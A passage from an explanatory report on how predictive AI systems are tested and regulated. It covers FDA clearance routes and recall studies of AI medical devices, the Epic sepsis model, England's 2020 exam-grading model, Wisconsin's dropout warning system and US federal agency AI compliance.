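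A hospital can get that comparison from the next stage by randomly choosing which wards receive the software first. The wards still waiting show what happens without it over the same months. If random selection is impossible, *DEPLOYR* suggests comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold. Suppose the software alerts nurses at a score of 70. Patients who score 69 and 71 are about equally sick, but only those who score 71 trigger an alert, so a clear difference in how the two groups fare is probably due to the alert. This method reveals little about the alert's effect on patients who score 95, whom nurses might have noticed anyway.

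Rare failures may not appear until late in the release. If a fault affects one patient in 5,000, a pilot with 100 patients has a 2% chance of including at least one case, and a stage with 1,000 patients has an 18% chance. The hospital would need about 15,000 patients for a 95% chance. By then it would probably be using the software on every ward, and nurses might have stopped doing some of their own checks.

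## Does the evidence required of medical AI predict recalls and performance?

Researchers can rarely compare the evidence behind AI systems with what happened to them later, but they can for medical devices in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, posts summaries of the evidence for them, and keeps a public database of recalls. Researchers have used these records to study whether devices with better evidence at authorisation had fewer problems afterwards.

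### Three routes to the US market

Nearly all AI devices reach US hospitals through the 510(k) route. The provider chooses a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market, and shows that its own device is "substantially equivalent". The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The provider of the software that warns nurses of patient deterioration might pick an older warning program and show that the new one does at least as well on stored patient records. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, note that clearance does not require a prospective test, which follows patients forward in time.

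A provider with no suitable predicate can request De Novo review if the device has low or moderate risk. It then has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, and later products can use the device as their predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, counted the AI devices that had taken each route by the end of August 2024:

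| Route | What the provider must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one | 877 (97.1%) |
| De Novo | The device itself is safe and effective | 22 (2.4%) |
| Premarket approval | The device itself is safe and effective, with clinical evidence | 2 (0.2%) |
| Exempt from 510(k) | No submission before release | 2 (0.2%) |

The 510(k) route makes sense for small changes, since a company that slightly improves its image viewer shouldn't have to repeat a trial. But equivalence can pass from one product to the next without anyone collecting new evidence. If program C is equivalent to B, and B was equivalent to A, a hospital that buys C is relying on A, which may never have been clinically tested. According to Windecker and colleagues, a provider can even use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate.

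### Medical software in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a class that requires review by a notified body. The more harm a wrong output could cause, the higher the class. The review resembles the one under the AI Act, though for medium-risk devices the notified body may read the technical documentation for only a sample of the provider's products.

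The documentation must include a clinical evaluation. For the warning software, the provider would have to show that the measurements the software uses are linked to deterioration, that it calculates the score correctly, and that the score is useful for the intended patients. This requirement is broader than showing equivalence to an older product, but it does not always call for a new trial. The provider can use published studies, existing data or, under strict conditions, data from an equivalent device.

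Outsiders can't easily tell whether the European approach works better. Windecker and colleagues point out that Europe has no public list of AI devices with the CE marking, so researchers cannot simply repeat the American studies there.

### Recalls of devices with and without clinical studies

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Faulty diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of these events.

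Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance. That share is high partly because many of the devices were new, and one cleared in early 2024 could only have had an early recall by November. But estimates that allow for the devices' ages also show the highest rate in the first year, with about 3.4% of devices recalled within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 4% of devices with reported validation had a recall, about 10% of the others would have one.

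It would be easy to conclude that clinical studies prevent recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, give reasons for caution. They used the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued, and at first sight the pattern looks the same:

| Clinical study in the FDA documents | Devices | Recalled |
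|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The two studies don't independently confirm each other, because both started from the FDA's list and most of the devices are in both. Lee and colleagues found 60 devices with recalls, while Ren and colleagues found 43. Three extra months of records can hardly explain that gap, so the teams probably matched devices to recalls differently.

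Ren and colleagues then adjusted for other differences between the devices and calculated a hazard ratio, which compares how fast recalls occur in two groups. Devices with missing information had a ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that reported a study, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. Because the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference. The paper still describes the risk as higher because it uses that label whenever the model gives at least an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1, which leaves up to a one in five chance that there is no increase.

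For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the model estimates a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if the provider reported a clinical study and 4.9% if not. The intervals, 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, largely overlap.

Much of the original gap may come from hardware. Devices that combine software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and hardware remained the strongest factor after adjustment, with a hazard ratio of 4.45. Invented numbers show how this could create a misleading pattern. Suppose that 10% of devices with hardware and 2% of software-only devices have recalls, whether or not anyone studied them, but that providers study hardware less often:

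| | With hardware | Software only | All devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clinical study | 15 of 150 (10%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 19 of 350 (5.4%) |
| Clinical study | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 15 of 550 (2.7%) |

In this example, unstudied devices have twice the recall rate of studied ones overall, even though the studies make no difference. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so hardware differences may account for part of their odds ratio.

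Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much, because their model also adjusts for the problems that users and providers reported for each device. If a device gives wrong results because nobody tested it properly, and is recalled for them, adjusting for reports of wrong results hides part of the harm caused by the missing test. Their statistical method also shrinks weak effects towards zero, which guards against false patterns among more than 30 factors but can make a real effect look smaller.

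A missing clinical study is still a reasonable warning sign for a buyer, though not a strong one, since 92% of the devices without a study had no recall. These figures also don't show that requiring studies would cut recalls by two-thirds, though the raw rates might suggest it.

### What recalls leave out

A recall is also an imperfect measure of whether a device works. In the US, the term covers corrections as well as removals, so a recall may mean that the provider sent out a software patch or new instructions while hospitals kept using the device. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that providers did not label as recalls. Two equally faulty devices could therefore be counted differently because one company called its fix a recall and the other released it as an ordinary software update.

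A recall also depends on someone noticing the fault, so a device that only three hospitals use could be much worse than a widely used one and never be recalled. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible reason is that these companies sell more units, so more people can find a problem.

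Some failures would not normally lead to a recall. For example, if the warning software loses accuracy in one hospital because of a new laboratory machine, the provider may see no defect in the product. Some recalls, such as those for overheating equipment, also have little to do with AI.

Ren and colleagues also compared recalls between devices with and without reports of use-related problems, such as people not using the device as the provider expected. Of the 31 devices with such reports, 12 (39%) had recalls, compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). This fits the chatbot study's finding that people can get poor results from a system that performs well on its own. But the reports came partly from notices that providers issue when they correct a device, and the study recorded only whether a problem had ever been reported, not whether the report came before the recall. Some of the reports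 could therefore have resulted from the recalls.

### Few trials measure what happens to patients

Recalls show only some of the devices that go wrong. To learn whether a device helps patients, researchers have to compare what happens to patients with and without it, and few providers have published such comparisons. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025:

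| Evidence found | Devices |
|---|---|
| On the FDA's list | 1,357 |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 (2.5%) |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 (0.9%) |
| Peer-reviewed publication from the trial | 12 (0.9%) |
| Trial mainly measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life | 3 (0.2%) |

Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older patients. Radiology had only three trials for its 1,059 devices.

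The census undercounts the evidence, though. The researchers found trials through registry numbers in the FDA's summaries, so they would miss any trial that a university ran later or that the provider never registered. Windecker and colleagues found 53 devices with prospective clinical studies in a smaller set of 903, 12 of them randomised. The census found 34 trials for 1,357 devices, and four of those trials were retrospective. Its figures are best read as a count of the trials that a buyer could trace from the FDA's documents.

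Some devices also don't need a trial that measures deaths. Tests of image quality might be enough for software that only makes a scan less blurry. The gap matters more for the warning software, because its purpose is to prevent harm to patients.

Even a reported clinical study can be weak evidence. Of the 505 devices with a reported study, 259 had FDA summaries that omitted the study's design, and only 183 had summaries that gave the sensitivity (the share of affected patients the device detects). A hospital may therefore know that a device was clinically studied without knowing how many patients it misses.

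### How often accuracy falls at a new hospital

External validation tests a system on data from different places or times than the data used to develop it. It is less demanding than an outcome trial, but it is a better guide than the provider's own test to how the system will perform for a buyer. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed such tests for 86 deep-learning algorithms that read medical images. Accuracy fell at least slightly for 70 of them (81%), by at least 5 percentage points for 42 (49%) and by at least 10 points for 21 (24%).

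A buyer should therefore expect some loss of performance, possibly a large one. If the provider of the warning software reports that it flags 72% of deteriorating patients, a hospital that needs at least 70% has almost no margin. The review covers only algorithms with published external results. Companies have little reason to publish poor results, so the losses may be larger among the algorithms it leaves out.

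### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a system that did worse in new hospitals is a sepsis model that closely resembles the warning software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, although it did not have FDA clearance, so it would not appear in the recall studies however badly it performed.

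University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021, three years after Epic released the model. They checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Epic had reported a substantially better figure.

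Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Abulibdeh and colleagues reported that it also raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Together these figures imply that only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

Epic disputed the study. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A hospital that read only the accuracy figure would not have known that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Here, too, a model could score well on a proxy without doing what doctors wanted.

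Later tests elsewhere also found that the Epic sepsis model performed poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported this in two county emergency departments. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so an alert that depends on the order may give them little new information.

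Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To make the results comparable, they set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

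| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of patients ranked correctly | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Alert threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version did better than the old one in all four systems. Epic had reported 83% to 86% from its own three test sites, so this time the developer's figures were a fair guide to accuracy elsewhere. But hospitals could not use those figures to choose the right threshold. If the Michigan hospital had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the patients it could catch at 14.

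The 60% also excludes some patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out people who developed sepsis in that time without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the rest catches only about 42% of the total.

The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. They found no rise in the sepsis rate after hospitals switched versions, which suggests the effect was small. They did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

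*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an accuracy figure depends on what researchers count. The team ran the new version of the sepsis model silently, without tuning it, in three hospitals near Boston and analysed 31,951 hospital stays in two ways.

Most studies use a single score for each patient. Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The model ranked 86% of pairs correctly by this method and gave six false alerts for every true one. But the method depends on knowing when sepsis will begin, and it ignores false alerts earlier in the stay.

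The researchers then checked, hour by hour, whether a high recent score meant that sepsis would follow within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert arrives. On this test, the model ranked only 62% of pairs correctly and gave 24 false alerts for every true one. The researchers also simulated a common remedy for too many alerts, muting the system for eight hours after each one, which meant that an early false alarm could silence a later true one. With muting, the share of pairs ranked correctly fell to 53%, barely better than guessing.

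A hospital can probably improve on those results by tuning the model. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions over a slightly longer 12-hour period, and found that the tuned model ranked 75% to 85% of pairs correctly. Even so, a provider asked for "the accuracy" could truthfully answer 86% or 62% for the same software on the same patients. The hospital should ask how many false alerts a nurse will receive for each correct one.

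According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one. External validation can improve a product, as it may have done here, but nothing guarantees that hospitals will act on the results.

### Clearances that expire

To address weak evidence, Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could either require prospective testing before clearance or issue clearances that lapse unless the provider supplies confirming data. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if the device had no public clinical data, no validation after release and no proof that it works in practice.

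Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that providers collect evidence in three stages. Before clearance, the provider would test the device on varied past data and report results by demographic group. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study with at least 500 participants. Afterwards, it would run trials at several centres with at least 2,000 participants, measuring outcomes such as death and serious illness.

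The usual objection to stricter rules is that they delay useful tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Its comments are about generative AI, not expiring clearances, but the concern applies to both. If the warning software does prevent deaths, patients it could have saved will die during each year spent waiting for a trial.

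This objection is stronger against trials before clearance than against clearances that lapse. Under an expiring clearance, hospitals can use the device while the provider collects the evidence. If the clearance runs out before the provider has that evidence, hospitals that depend on the device would have to find a replacement. Of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues studied, 398 (44%) had no clinical study in their FDA documents, and some of those may work well but earn too little to pay for one. Small companies would be affected most.

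The proposed trials might also be too small to show whether the software reduces deaths. With 1,000 patients in each group and a usual death rate of 4%, a trial would have the customary 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the software cut the death rate roughly in half, to about 1.9%, which few warning systems are likely to do.

Five years is also a long time to wait, since half of the recalls in Ren and colleagues' study came within about 15 months of authorisation. A more useful rule might require the provider to report error rates from several hospitals after the first year, broken down by age and other relevant groups, and require outcome trials only for devices that claim to save lives. Hospitals could take much of this data from their existing records. The provider would need their cooperation but would not have to delay releasing the product.

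Under the EU's 2017 regulation, medical-device certificates already expire after at most five years. Renewal requires another review by the notified body, but not necessarily a trial. The usefulness of an expiry date depends on the evidence that the provider needs for renewal.

### How the FDA plans to monitor devices in use

Providers must already report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Like incident reports under the AI Act, these reports depend on someone connecting the harm to the device. The agency's recent steps could lead to more systematic monitoring, but most are still at an early stage.

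On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on how to assess their risks, test them before release and monitor them afterwards. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, hospitals and device companies all took part. The FDA's paper creates no duties, and most of the devices in the recall studies use older kinds of AI.

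The FDA has also contracted ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, to help develop a way of measuring how AI devices perform over time in clinical use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract in November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable. If the project produces comparable error rates from many hospitals, researchers could use them instead of recalls to find out which kinds of evidence before release predict good performance.

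ECRI runs a network through which hospitals report problems with medical devices. In August, it opened the network to AI errors, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026). This will help with failures that staff notice, but ECRI won't be able to tell how common they are unless it also knows how often hospitals use each device.

Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide in advance who can switch a device off, and questioned how much protection a human reviewer provides. A hospital that requires a doctor to look at every X-ray still doesn't know how often a quick glance catches the AI's mistakes. It could find out by having a second doctor recheck a random sample.

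Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. These models have an advantage over the Epic model because their developers can test them on the patients they will serve.

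### Certificates for hospitals

Private organisations have moved faster than the FDA, but they assess the hospital rather than the device. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops good practice for the field. CHAI said then that detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. Both appeared within about a week of each other in 2026, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Joint Commission introduced the certification in early June.

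The Joint Commission's voluntary AI certification covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and training and transparency, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Organisations can apply even if the Joint Commission does not accredit them. Hackensack Meridian Health, in New Jersey, was the first health system to earn the certification, according to Hughes's *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (2026).

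The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the programme does not evaluate individual AI products or decide whether a particular use is appropriate. A certified hospital could therefore use a poor sepsis model. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation, but certifying the hospital has an advantage over certifying the software's provider, because the hospital sees the patients the software misses, sets the alert threshold and decides how many nurses are there to respond. A certificate that led the hospital to measure those things would address many of the problems the Epic studies found.

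Whether it does so depends on how closely the assessors look at monitoring. They could accept a written plan, or ask for last month's count of missed patients and false alerts and what the hospital did about them. A hospital that can produce those figures has probably learned more about its software than anyone else could learn from the certificate.

The American College of Radiology announced a similar programme for radiology departments in December 2026. It will evaluate how they govern, introduce and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Radiology is a good place to test whether accreditation predicts performance, because most of the authorised devices are for radiology and doctors can often check a reading against a later scan or biopsy. To run that test, the college would need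 to record error rates at the pilot sites and at similar departments outside the programme, starting before the first site is accredited.

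## What have schools learned from predictive systems that were tested first?

A school may wait years to find out whether a forecast about a student was right, whereas a hospital usually learns within days whether a patient deteriorated. Even so, detailed public records exist for two systems that made forecasts about students: a model that replaced exams in England in 2020, and a system in Wisconsin that predicted which students would fail to finish school on time.

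According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, the EU's AI Act treats four uses of AI in education as high-risk: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what students have learned, assessing which level of education suits them, and detecting cheating in tests. These systems are considered high-risk because they can shape a person's education and career, according to the European Commission's *Recital 56*. The wording quoted by Limante (2026) in *AI in Education* also covers evaluations that steer how someone learns, so a tutoring program that chooses each lesson from a student's test scores could be high-risk.

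A grading model like England's would very probably count as high-risk if a school in the EU used it. A dropout warning system is harder to classify because it predicts whether students will finish school rather than evaluating what they have learned. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems in education will normally assess these systems themselves.

### How England's model set grades

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. Students still needed results for GCSEs, which they take at 16, and A levels, which universities use to select applicants at 18. For each subject, teachers sent in a ranking of their students and the grade they thought each would have achieved, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, a report by the exam regulator Ofqual.

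The teachers graded generously. They would have given 13.9% of A level entries the top grade, A*, compared with 7.7% in 2019, and 65% a B or better, compared with 51.1%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so accepting every grade would have penalised students with cautious teachers.

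Ofqual therefore used a statistical model for all but the smallest classes. For each subject in each school, the model predicted the share of students who would reach a given grade or better:

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share who reached that grade in recent years (three years for A levels). The model adjusts *c* for changes in the students' ability, using their earlier exam results. It uses the national pattern to predict the share who should have reached the grade among the school's past students (*p*) and its current ones (*q*). Some students have no earlier results on record, so the model shrinks the adjustment using *r*, the proportion of past or current students who have such results, whichever is lower.

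Ofqual's report works through an example of a school with 35 students in a subject. For a B or better, *c* was 42.7%, *p* was 38.3%, *q* was 43.7% and *r* was 0.89:

*P* = 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%.

That comes to 16.6 of the 35 students, so the top 17 in the teachers' ranking got at least a B, and the 18th got a C. Exam boards then adjusted the grade boundaries nationally to keep overall standards in line with earlier years, moving the students closest to a boundary first.

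For a class of this size, the model did not use the grades that teachers had proposed. If nobody at a school had got an A* in three years, and its new students had the same earlier results as their predecessors, the model would predict no A* grades there, however good the best student was.

### Why small classes got different treatment

A few past results are a poor guide to how the next few students will do, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of students entered this year and the total entered in the past years used by the model, an average that stays low if either number is low. If this mean was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. Above 15, Ofqual used only the model, and in between it mixed the two.

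Suppose a school has 8 students taking German this year and had 24 over the previous three years. The harmonic mean is 2 ÷ (1/8 + 1/24) = 12. The teachers' grades then get a weight of (15 − 12) ÷ (15 − 5), or 30%, and the model gets the other 70%.

This made statistical sense, but it let students in small classes benefit more from their teachers' generous grading. Ofqual knew this would happen. In a simulation in which teachers placed 30% of students a grade too high, the rule raised the share of A* grades in A level German by 5.9 percentage points. Ofqual could have compensated by lowering grades in larger classes, but decided this would be unfair to those students.

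### What Ofqual had tested

Ofqual and the exam boards compared 11 versions of the model by using earlier results to predict 2019 grades and comparing the predictions with students' actual grades. The chosen version was among the most accurate and was fairly easy for exam boards to run. In 51 of 55 A level subjects, its prediction was within one grade of the actual result for more than 90% of students, excluding schools with fewer than 10 students in the subject. Ofqual also checked a sample of subjects for links between the model's errors and the sex, ethnicity and poverty of a school's students, and found mostly very small effects.

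Coming within one grade is an easy standard to meet. In the example school, Ofqual could have given all 89 past students a C and been within one grade for 62 of them (70%). The measure also counts a B as accurate for a student who should have had an A, even though university offers depend on exact grades.

The tests also used better information than the model would have in 2020. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings from 2019, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks. Teachers would sometimes rank students wrongly, so the model was probably less accurate in 2020 than in the tests. The comparison of models also left out the special rule for small classes. Ofqual could not test whether the model was more accurate than the teachers' own grades, because it had no equivalent grades from an earlier year.

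The checks for bias used averages across schools with different kinds of students, so they could not show what would happen to an exceptional student at a school with poor past results. A model can be right on average for schools in poor areas and still give the best students there grades that are too low.

### Why the grades were withdrawn

In a letter of 6 August 2020, a week before the A level results, Ofqual (2020) gave an assurance that national results would be similar to the previous year's. They were, with the share of A level grades at A or above rising by only 2.4 percentage points. Ofqual also reported that 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but that figure included every A that the model had lowered to a B.

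Students who had lost university places protested that the model had based their grades on their school's past results. Four days after the results came out, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades as the basis for awards. Students kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

Ofqual had set the model to match the national totals, so the close match was not evidence that individual students got the right grades. The tests checked whether errors were linked to the kinds of students a school had, but not which students within a school would be affected, or whether students would accept a limit based on other people's results. Nobody can say how many individual grades were wrong, because students did not sit the exams that summer.

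### Wisconsin's dropout forecasts

From 2012, Wisconsin's education department used its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to forecast whether students in grades 5 to 8, roughly ages 10 to 14, would graduate from high school on time. Researchers could check these forecasts. DEWS used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and race. Schools could look up each student's score and risk label (low, moderate or high).

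Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 students who had received scores in grade 8:

| Label | Share of students each year | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | Under 70% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | 83% | Nearly 97% |

Given one student who graduated on time and one who did not, DEWS in use ranked the pair correctly 80% of the time. That was somewhat below the 86% estimated in an early paper on DEWS, but the system still separated students by risk fairly well. Its scores understated students' chances of graduating on time, which matters less if schools only use them to decide whom to help first.

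Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped students by comparing those just above and just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk. With the system's usual margin of error, a student with a predicted 75.4% chance of graduating got the high-risk label, while one with 75.6% got the moderate one. These students are almost identical apart from the label, so a clear difference in their graduation rates would probably come from how schools responded to the label.

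Among 1,888 students close to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 11.6. If every student with the label gained that much, about 340 more would graduate each year, but the data are also compatible with no benefit. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect this size, the researchers would have needed roughly four times as many students near the cut-off.

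The weak result does not seem to be due to scores going unused, because the analysis covered only districts that logged on at least once a year. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. A school might have offered tutoring, a meeting with a counsellor or no help at all.

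Randomised trials of similar systems have also been disappointing. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which roughly half the schools introduced an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but no improvement in the other outcomes measured, such as suspensions and low grades.

### Did schools need individual scores?

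Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether schools needed a forecast for each student. They trained one model on everything known about the students and another only on facts about their schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income. They tested both on about 40,000 other students and looked at the 11% each model ranked most at risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the simpler model's group.

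The researchers argue that the two would be equally useful for choosing whom to help. If extra support raises anyone's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it produces as many extra graduates in one group as in the other. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, so the state could also spend the money on smaller classes or better facilities, which help a whole school.

The argument depends on support working equally well for everyone who isn't almost certain to graduate. The full model's group has 39 students per 100 who would otherwise fail to graduate on time, and the simpler model's group has 32. If support instead helped a quarter of these students graduate on time, using the full model would help about a fifth more of them. The simpler model also misses struggling students at good schools. Wisconsin could not tell which assumption was closer to the truth without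 records of what help each student got and whether it worked.

### False alarms and the state's response

When DEWS predicted that a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, according to The Markup's *Stitching Your Own Safety Net* (2023). Some of the students it was wrong about may have graduated because a school helped them, but even the upper end of Perdomo and colleagues' interval, 11.6 points, is too small to account for most of them.

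False alarms were also 42 percentage points more common for Black students than for White students, and 18 points more common for Hispanic students than for White students. These figures come from Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*, a summary of an article by the news organisation The Markup.

Perdomo and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite pattern. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A school that helped students with the lowest scores first would therefore reach White students before non-White students at equal risk.

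Different ways of counting errors can produce such contrasts. Suppose that 10% of one group and 50% of another are labelled high-risk, and that in both groups 70% of labelled students and 97% of the rest graduate. The label is equally accurate in both groups, yet 7% of graduates in the first group had been labelled high-risk, compared with 42% in the second. Which kind of error matters more depends on what the label leads to. If it brings tutoring, the main worry is students who need help but aren't labelled. If it mostly lowers teachers' expectations, labelling students who would graduate does more harm.

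In October 2023, after The Markup's investigation, the state removed the scores from school dashboards and was considering changes to the algorithm, according to The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023). Students wrote that article, and they had learned about DEWS only because a reporter contacted them.

### What English schools can check before buying AI

Schools now also buy chatbots, tutoring programs and marking tools. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets out product safety standards for England that suppliers should meet and schools can use when choosing a product. The latest version, dated 19 January 2026, added standards on children's development.

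Suppliers should state what a product is for and back their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". They should test it with a realistic range of users, and test each new version for safety before release. Products for students should block harmful content and alert staff to signs of distress. The products should also give hints before answers, provide a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt, and show teachers how often students ask the software to do the work for them.

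These standards cover more of what happens in a classroom than a certificate for the supplier's management would. But they set no minimum accuracy for marking and require no outside assessor, so suppliers can assess their own products. In *Choosing AI for your school?*, Urquhart (2026) says that the AI tools from her own organisation, Oak, exceed the standards, which may be true but is a first-party assessment. The guidance also gives no evidence that students learn more with products that meet it, and Common Sense Media's ratings concern risks to children rather than learning.

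A school can check an AI marking tool itself by having teachers mark 100 of its own students' essays without seeing the AI's marks. If the marks agree on 85 essays, the true rate of agreement is probably between 77% and 91%. The school should also look at the 15 disagreements, since a tool whose harsh marks fall mainly on students still learning English could have the same agreement rate as one whose errors are spread evenly.

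Tutoring software needs a different test, because students may get more exercises right with its help and still learn less. A group of schools could randomly choose which classes get the software first, then compare all the classes on an exam that students take without it.

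## What have assessments of public-service systems caught and missed?

Some governments publish whether they assessed an AI system and what they then did with it, so outsiders can sometimes see what the assessment changed. The largest set of records comes from US federal agencies. White House memorandum M-25-21 gave them until 3 April 2026 to either stop using their high-impact AI or apply safeguards to it, such as testing, impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal.

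### The April deadline

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has more high-impact AI than any other agency, filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed uses. These include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to the stage before deployment. Elsewhere the picture was mixed:

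| Department or agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short, and listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, though its inventory showed the independent review as incomplete |
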